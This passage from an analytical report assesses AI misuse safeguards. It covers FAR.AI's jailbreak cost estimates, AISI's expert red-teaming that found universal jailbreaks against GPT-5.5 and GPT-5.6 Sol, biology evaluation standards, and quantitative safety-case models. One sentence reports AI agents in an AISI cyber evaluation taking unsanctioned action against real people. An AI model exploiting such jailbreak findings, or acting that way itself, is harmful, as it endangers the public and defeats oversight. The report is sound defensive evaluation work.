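The $58 and $278 are simple averages. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that they spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and several of the 63 may be near-copies of each other. The researchers therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who works through the combinations in random order:

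cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × duplication factor

This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. He tests the remaining combinations on 103 requests in all, to be reasonably sure they are universal. The duplication factor is 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common, and grows as they overlap.

By this method, excluding biology, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simple average ranks the models in the same order but ranks the domains differently. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but is the most expensive of its four by this method, at $206. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay roughly five to eleven times as much, so even for a fixed model and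 a fixed set of attacks, the cost is known only to within about a factor of ten.

The $14,200 is a lower bound that depends on how many combinations were tested. When 1,000 combinations produce no universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three successes per 1,000, and Timm and colleagues calculated the cost of finding one at that rate. They give the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as for everything on Fable 5 and Sol. If they had tested 2,000 combinations and still found nothing, the lower bound on cost would have roughly doubled, although the models would have been no stronger.

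The bound also applies only to someone who searches the way FAR.AI did. An attacker with a better method might find a jailbreak for less.

### The UK AI Security Institute's results

AISI had a better method than FAR.AI, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5 that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak obtained prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. When FAR.AI later tried its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5, none was universal in any domain.

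OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI's report, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented AISI from checking the final safeguards. AISI gives the same account, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside tests, in cybersecurity and biology. That result doesn't show how long the same testers would have needed to find new jailbreaks.

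AISI also broke the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the same safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI states that it mitigated all the private testers' findings before launch. It says only that it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and it does not report that AISI confirmed the fixes.

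### Opposite results on one model

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, although AISI had found one in every round so far. Both results can be right because the two organisations ran very different tests.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Fixed combinations of mostly public techniques | Jailbreaks that experts developed for this system |
| Access | The same as any paying customer | Live classifier labels, the exact policy wording and the safety reasoner's chain of thought |
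| Effort | 1,500 combinations | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak |
| Tasks | Single requests, sometimes with a scripted follow-up | Included long agentic tasks |
| System | After launch | Versions that OpenAI was still improving |

The first two rows probably matter most. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says the test is deliberately easier than it could be, since it leaves out attackers who see a refusal, adjust and try again. AISI's testers could adjust, and they could also see which part of a prompt had triggered a classifier. Given the last row, a reading more favourable to OpenAI is also possible: its fixes may have worked, and AISI would have needed longer against the system that FAR.AI tested. Nobody has published a test that could show whether this is right.

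A dollar figure also needs a description of the attacker. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the six hours that AISI spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200 that FAR.AI calculates for a random search against a model that withstands its attacks. The expert is cheaper only if the attacker can find one and give them the same view of the safeguards.

If security is measured by effort, as proposed earlier, FAR.AI tested a point near the start of the curve and AISI tested one much further along. By the rule of three, someone who tried 100 random combinations on Sol would have at most about a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given domain, and the true chance may be far lower. Against experts with AISI's access and a few days to spend, the credit in cybersecurity is close to 1. A serious attacker would probably fall between the two, being skilled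 and adaptive but unable to see the classifiers' decisions. Neither organisation tested that case, and an average of their results would not apply to any attacker.

### The record of rising times

AISI also has evidence that expert attacks now take longer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) reported that the team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The team had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

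The increase is probably real. If successes arrived at a constant rate and the two models were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about 2% of cases. But Davies's team broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so part of the increase may have arisen only because that attack had stopped working. A single measured time is also a poor estimate of the average. Under the same assumption, one success after seven hours is consistent with an average anywhere from 2 to 280 hours.

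Davies calls the time needed to jailbreak a model a rough metric, and in his figures it varies widely by subject. On one model, jailbreaks took around five hours for biological misuse requests and around 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A credit based on the five-hour figure would be far too high for most kinds of misuse on that model. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

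He attributes the improvement to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, and not to smarter models. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a graduate-level science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack, so analysts have reason not to assume that a more capable successor will be harder to jailbreak.

It is hard to tell whether jailbreak times kept rising after December 2025. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 do not exceed the seven hours in the talk, but Davies doesn't give the domain or level of access for the seven hours. He also says that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress, so a constant jailbreak time could mean that the safeguards were improving. It would not mean that users were any safer from attackers who had improved at the same pace.

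### Biology tests without a common standard

Testers of biology safeguards don't agree on what a safeguard should block. OpenAI's test of its GPT-5.6 monitoring system implies a risk reduction factor of about 19 in biology, but SecureBio's BioTIER test of GPT-5.6 Sol implies a factor of about 3.

Both organisations' results could be correct. OpenAI measured whether its monitor flagged content that OpenAI's policy prohibits, while SecureBio measured whether the system refused prompts that SecureBio considers high-risk. If the policy permits some of what SecureBio would refuse, the monitor can work as designed and still fail SecureBio's test. Sol may also have given harmless answers to some of the prompts it didn't refuse. An analyst would have to read the prompts and answers to know which explanation is closer to the truth.

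SecureBio had more independence than most testers. It says that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but that SecureBio kept control of its own methods. However, most of its work tested capabilities, and OpenAI switched off its biology filters for those tests. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after the limited release on 26 June, too late to affect the decision to make that release.

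GovAI, an AI governance research centre, has proposed a way to make such results comparable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | How it would help a risk account |
|---|---|
| Report performance on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with false-positive rates | Allows comparison between companies at known refusal rates |
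| Standardize reports of how easily safeguards can be bypassed and how well the model performs afterwards | Gives a failure rate against attackers, and the harm that a failure allows |
| Report on every major deployment configuration | Separates the public product from exempted users |
| Specify how safeguards get stronger as a model gives more biological help | Links the required credit to the danger |
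| Report how the developer reassesses safeguards after new findings | Shows when an old credit has expired |
| Offer trusted access to vetted researchers | Takes some legitimate users out of the false refusals |
| Add oversight wherever the developer relaxes restrictions | Gives exempted users a safeguard that can earn its own credit |

The second recommendation would help most, because SecureBio's and OpenAI's detection rates don't measure how much effort an attacker would need. The third might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic, but only if Anthropic had thought to list that route as a separate configuration.

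GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of results into a judgement of whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a given type of attacker. Like the security levels for industrial control systems, they could record which attackers a measured failure rate applies to, but they couldn't replace the rate. GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations concentrate on the model's own safeguards and don't cover the whole stack, which includes access controls and monitoring after release.

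### Publication, review and retesting

A risk account can use an outside test only if somebody publishes the results, and the bounties' non-disclosure agreements hinder publication. Government test results can be just as hard to see. For example, the public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards mainly from Anthropic.

Developers often see a report before the public does. Timm and colleagues gave the companies an unredacted version so they could correct factual errors and improve their security. This is sensible because a tester can misunderstand how a system works, and the review evidently didn't stop FAR.AI from publishing results that embarrassed two of the companies. FAR.AI has also helped Anthropic, one of the companies it ranked, by attacking its classifiers. Readers worried about bias can apply for the unredacted report, but FAR.AI shares it only with governments,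 safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers.

OpenAI wrote the summary of AISI's safeguard results for GPT-5.6 that appears in its system card. The summary includes findings that reflect badly on OpenAI's safeguards, which makes it more credible. But a developer who writes the summary can choose how much to disclose. OpenAI doesn't state how many jailbreaks AISI found, how many rounds there were or how many hours each jailbreak took, which an analyst would need to know to estimate a rate.

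The record is weakest on what happens after a fix. AISI never confirmed OpenAI's final repair of GPT-5.5. If developers had to repeat the affected checks after every repair, as plant owners do, a safeguard would get only the credit its failed test supported until the repair was verified. Developers would then have a strong incentive to get the configuration right for the retest.

The same difficulty is greater with a new model. OpenAI says that it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions for GPT-6 Astra, which is also far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The July results are for Sol, so they can't confirm or refute that claim. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, which would at least show whether a new model still withstands the old attacks.

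Developers also have a fair reason to be careful about access. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened the security of its tests. A tester who has the safety reasoner's chain of thought and a collection of working jailbreaks holds what an attacker would want. This justifies security requirements for testers, but not keeping the success rate secret, because attackers learn little from a count of failures.

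### From voluntary to mandatory checks

FAR.AI used ordinary accounts, so it could run its test without anyone's permission, but AISI's deeper tests depended on developers' cooperation. AISI's collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and it has also announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Under such arrangements, developers who volunteer get the most scrutiny, even though others may need it more. Of the four companies FAR.AI tested, the two with the strongest results have worked with outside experts on their classifiers for more than a year.

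Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. There are exceptions, such as when a company searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code is binding, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with it. Even when an outside evaluator takes part, how much an analyst can conclude depends on the access and time the evaluator gets.

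In the United States, Illinois has an audit law and California has a registry of auditors. Registration can help a buyer or regulator find a qualified auditor and hold that person responsible. How much an audit helps justify a credit depends on what the auditor examines. A company may pass an audit that checks only whether it followed its own safety policy, even while a universal jailbreak still works on its system. The result can go into a risk account if the auditor attacks the live system with a stated budget and published grading rules. IEC 61511 calls for both records and tests as evidence.

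In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could check what outside attacks cannot reveal, such as which traffic bypasses the classifiers, how long each reported jailbreak went unfixed and whether the tested version is the one customers use. They might have noticed Anthropic's contractor exemption, for example. Whether anyone outside the company would have learned of it depends on the publication terms, which will matter as much for embedded evaluators as they do for bounty participants.

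## A worked account of credited risk reduction

Even an evaluator with full access to a developer's systems would have to combine several kinds of evidence into one account. The example below does this for a hypothetical developer that runs two classifiers. All its inputs are invented, and most come from earlier examples.

### The combined calculation

Each classifier has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05. An analyst who treats the two as independent multiplies their PFDs, gets 0.0025 and claims credit for a 400-fold reduction in risk. If 20% of each classifier's failures come from causes that disable both (β = 0.2), the pair's PFD rises to 0.0116 and the credit falls to 86-fold.

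Some attackers also have a working jailbreak. Suppose that 10% of them have access to any current one, and that a jailbreak is open 13.3% of the time. At a random moment, 1.33% of attackers get through with certainty, and the rest face the two classifiers as before:

0.0133 + 0.9867 × 0.0116 = 0.0247

The product credit is therefore 40, and more than half of the remaining successes come from people with a jailbreak. Finally, suppose that half the blocked attackers switch to another model (q = 0.5), where they are a fifth as likely to succeed (s = 0.2):

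0.0247 + 0.9753 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.122

| Calculation | Remaining risk | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent classifiers | 0.0025 | 400 |
| With common causes | 0.0116 | 86 |
| With open jailbreaks (product credit) | 0.0247 | 40 |
| With displacement (overall credit) | 0.122 | 8 |

The developer should report both the 40 and the 8. Suppose attackers would succeed once a decade if the model had no classifiers. With the classifiers, they succeed about once in 82 years, counting those who switch. If the product didn't exist and everyone looked elsewhere in the same way, they would succeed once a century. The guarded product therefore adds about 0.0022 successes a year, or one in 450 years, compared with 0.09 a year for the unguarded product. The analyst who multiplied the two PFDs would have predicted one success in 4,000 years.

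If 1% of attackers also obtained an exemption from both classifiers, the product credit would fall from 40 to 29.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges are wide because we have little evidence to narrow them. The low value for the time a jailbreak stays open assumes a one-day repair, and the high value assumes attackers rework each repaired jailbreak within a week.

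| Input | Value used | Range tried | Product credit | Overall credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD of each classifier | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 65 to 13 | 8.8 to 5.9 |
| β | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 63 to 16 | 8.8 to 6.4 |
| Attackers with access to a current jailbreak | 10% | 1% to 100% | 77 to 7 | 9.0 to 4.4 |
| Time a jailbreak is open | 13.3% | 1.1% to 66.7% | 79 to 13 | 9.0 to 5.9 |
| q | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 40 | 40 to 4.5 |
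| s | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 40 | 40 to 2.0 |

For the product credit, the share of attackers with a jailbreak matters most, mainly because it is so uncertain. Halving or doubling it changes the credit about as much as halving or doubling the classifiers' PFD does. A developer can't measure this share by testing classifiers. For the overall credit, s matters most, and it depends on what other companies release.

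Errors can also combine. If the classifiers' PFD, β, s and the share of attackers with a jailbreak were all twice as high, the product credit would be 14 and the overall credit 3.9. If all four were half as high, the credits would be 104 and 17.

Test results from OpenAI suggest that a β of 0.2 may be too low. The monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 87.7% of harmful biology examples when checking the prompt, 89.7% when checking the answer and 94.8% overall. The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it presumably counts an example as caught if either check flagged it. Two independent checks would then have missed 1.3% of the examples, but the system missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, independent checks would have missed 5.1%, and the system missed 19.4%.

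Fitting the beta-factor model to these results gives a β of about 0.42 for biology and 0.86 for cybersecurity. These values lower the product credit in the illustration to 29 and 18, respectively. Two separately trained classifiers might overlap less than two checks by one system, and OpenAI chose difficult examples. But the test doesn't cover the jailbreaks that defeat both checks at once, because nobody in it adapted to the safeguards.

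### A safety case based on attackers' effort

A developer could argue that its safeguards are adequate without assigning them a probability of failure on demand (PFD). In a safety case, as AISI describes it, the developer precisely defines "safe", collects evidence and sets out an argument that links the two. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a safety case for the claim that a hypothetical AI assistant does not raise expected harm above a chosen threshold.

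The evidence starts with red-teaming. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many of them each red-teamer gets answered as the hours pass. This gives a curve of the effort needed to evade the safeguards, much like the one proposed for computer security in the 1990s. Clymer and colleagues then convert effort into harm:

expected annual harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

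Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates this harm with the guarded assistant and with no assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, which corresponds to the 0.0022 successes a year in the illustration.

In this model the safeguards lengthen an attempt, and attackers fail by giving up. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can use two a day, so the project takes 30 days with an unguarded model. If each request also takes a day of jailbreaking, it takes 90 days. Suppose that attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, and that only those who get all 60 answers succeed. Then 37% would last 30 days but only 5% would last 90, which gives a credit of 7.4. If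 the mean were 60 days, the credit would be 2.7. If a novice could find a universal jailbreak in five days and then use it freely, the project would take 35 days and the credit would be only 1.2. (These numbers are invented.)

Some safeguards need a separate test. If the developer banned red-teamers every time they triggered a classifier, the red-teamers would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In Clymer and colleagues' account, the developer lets them continue, tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. To test repairs when jailbreaks are rare, the developer makes variations of each jailbreak found and gives them to different red-teamers.

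Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, then checked it by simulating the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. In their example, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to finish their projects. A month would be too slow to stop someone who needs four days, and they leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

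The safety case covers only novices, whom it defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer must show separately that the assistant can't add serious risk by helping anyone else. That would be hard to show for a model that gives experts substantial help in cybersecurity.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer could choose cautious versions of them all. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The model represents attackers' persistence better than a single PFD does, but experts still have to estimate how patient attackers are. In the example above, doubling that estimate cut the credit by almost two thirds. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the approach as one possible way to get from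 test results to a release decision.

### Evaluation without a risk figure

A developer can also follow the five steps in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which don't require an estimate of harm. The developer in the illustration could apply them as follows.

| Step | In the illustration |
|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve | Stop novices who use public jailbreaks from getting help with a named kind of attack |
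| List the safeguards | Two classifiers, any customer vetting, and the repair of jailbreaks |
| Document evidence that they are sufficient | Attacks on the whole system, some of them by outside testers |
| Plan regular reassessment | A new test after each major jailbreak or model change |
| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough | A written justification for outsiders to criticise |

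AISI divides safeguards into those that block harmful behaviour, those that keep attackers from getting access, and those that maintain the other two. Repair therefore counts as a safeguard in its own right. In the illustration, cutting the share of time a jailbreak is open from 13.3% to 1.1% nearly doubles the product credit, so a list of classifiers alone would omit an important safeguard.

The procedure requires a developer to specify which attackers it has in mind, and outsiders can check whether the tests match those attackers. But two developers could complete all five steps with very different standards of "enough" and both conclude that their safeguards are sufficient.

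### Quantitative models of misuse

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate the harm itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build each scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. They first use historical data to estimate these factors for attackers without AI, then ask experts how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. A simulation draws values from the experts' estimates thousands of times and produces a range for annual harm.

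The four factors include no separate term for the developer's safeguards. In the sample question for experts, a criminal group has "full access" to the model. The result is therefore closest to the risk from an unguarded model, and an analyst has to account for the safeguards afterwards.

The credit should apply only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose that a type of attack would cause $10 million of damage a year without AI and $30 million if attackers had full access to the model. With a PFD of 0.0247, and ignoring other models, about $10.5 million of damage a year would remain with the classifiers in place. Dividing the whole $30 million by 40 would give $0.75 million, which wrongly credits the classifiers with stopping attacks that never involved AI.

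Safeguards may also affect several factors at once. A refusal can deter some attackers, slow others and make a particular step less likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although more people might try when success is more likely. In the illustration, if attackers made twice as many attempts while a jailbreak was open, 23.5% of attempts would happen during those periods instead of 13.3%, and the product credit would fall from 40 to 29.

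*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI models available at the time increased the estimated risk. In a detailed study of one scenario, nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but the number of attackers is also one of the things an AI developer knows least about.

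The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. Their checks on the method are encouraging but small. In one, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. That suggests a reviewer can catch large errors, but he was one person in one field, and biology has fewer people who know both the subject and AI.

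### How developers argue that their safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to determine that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The published system card for GPT-5.6 summarises a longer internal report, which an internal advisory group used to make its recommendation. OpenAI bases its argument on threat models, detection rates, red-teaming and account enforcement. It accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make them require considerable time and effort from an attacker. The card gives no figure for the remaining risk and no threshold for how many hours of attacker effort would be enough.

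OpenAI also says that it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers and offline safeguards so that their failures are less correlated. This is a sensible response to common-cause failure, but the card doesn't report how much correlation remains, so an analyst who wanted to credit the separation would still have to guess β.

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a model in May 2025. It has published more of the evidence that a risk account needs, mainly from its bounties. To estimate the remaining risk from those results, an outsider would also have to estimate who the real attackers are, how long they try and where they go when blocked.

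Google DeepMind favours safety cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds, both intended to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm. Once the model has them, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk low enough. The phrase "tolerably low" doesn't specify a frequency, whereas the owner of an industrial plant who called a risk tolerable would normally be able to give one.

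*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated AI Lab Watch commentary, argues that OpenAI and especially Anthropic published decent evidence that their biology safeguards are fairly robust, though neither made a full safety case. It says Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. In practice, each company decides for itself what "sufficient" means.

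### Whether the number helps

One reason to publish a number is that other people can find mistakes in it. Murray and colleagues argue that public estimates let experts see exactly where they disagree, and that a specific forecast can turn out wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers have to review it, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

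In the illustration, one analyst might claim a product credit of 40 and another a credit of 7. If they published only their conclusions, one would call the safeguards strong and the other weak. Publishing their calculations would show that they disagree only about whether 10% or 100% of attackers can get a current jailbreak, and they could then look for evidence on that.

A developer can also use the number to choose between improvements. Adding a third classifier with the same shared weaknesses would raise the product credit from 40 to 43, while cutting the repair time from 14 days to 7 would raise it to 54. Faster repair is the better choice if more than about 2.5% of attackers have access to a current jailbreak. The developer can make this decision without knowing whether the true credit is 20 or 80.

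Critics can object that a number makes guesses look precise, and the overall credit of 8 is a good example. Suppose the analyst chose an s of 0.2 because she thinks there is an 80% chance that other models are useless for the attack and a 20% chance that they are just as good. The average remaining risk is still 0.122, but the overall credit is 40 in the first case and 2 in the second. Officials who planned for a credit of 8 would be prepared for neither, so she should publish both cases along with the average.

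The other objection is that a published credit invites multiplication. Suppose the developer adds account bans that stop 90% of the attackers who get past the classifiers by ordinary luck. Someone who saw the product credit of 40 might multiply it by 10 and claim 400. But if the bans depend on classifier flags, attackers with a working jailbreak may never trigger one, and the credit rises only to 69:

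0.0133 + 0.9867 × 0.0116 × 0.1 = 0.0144

Similarly, if a safety case rests on ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it, and that simple ways of combining these confidence levels often assume without good reason that the claims are independent.

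Replacing the number with words wouldn't solve either problem, because people would still make the same guesses but combine them less visibly. Reporting a range would help more. In the sensitivity table, the product credit stays between 10 and 100 unless more than about two-thirds of attackers have access to a current jailbreak. A developer could therefore defend a product credit of "10 to 100" much more easily than one of 40, provided it named the attackers the range covers. Experts who can find a new jailbreak within hours would need a separate entry, and the credit for them could be close to 1. The overall credit is harder to give a range for, because it rises above 10 when s falls below about 0.15.
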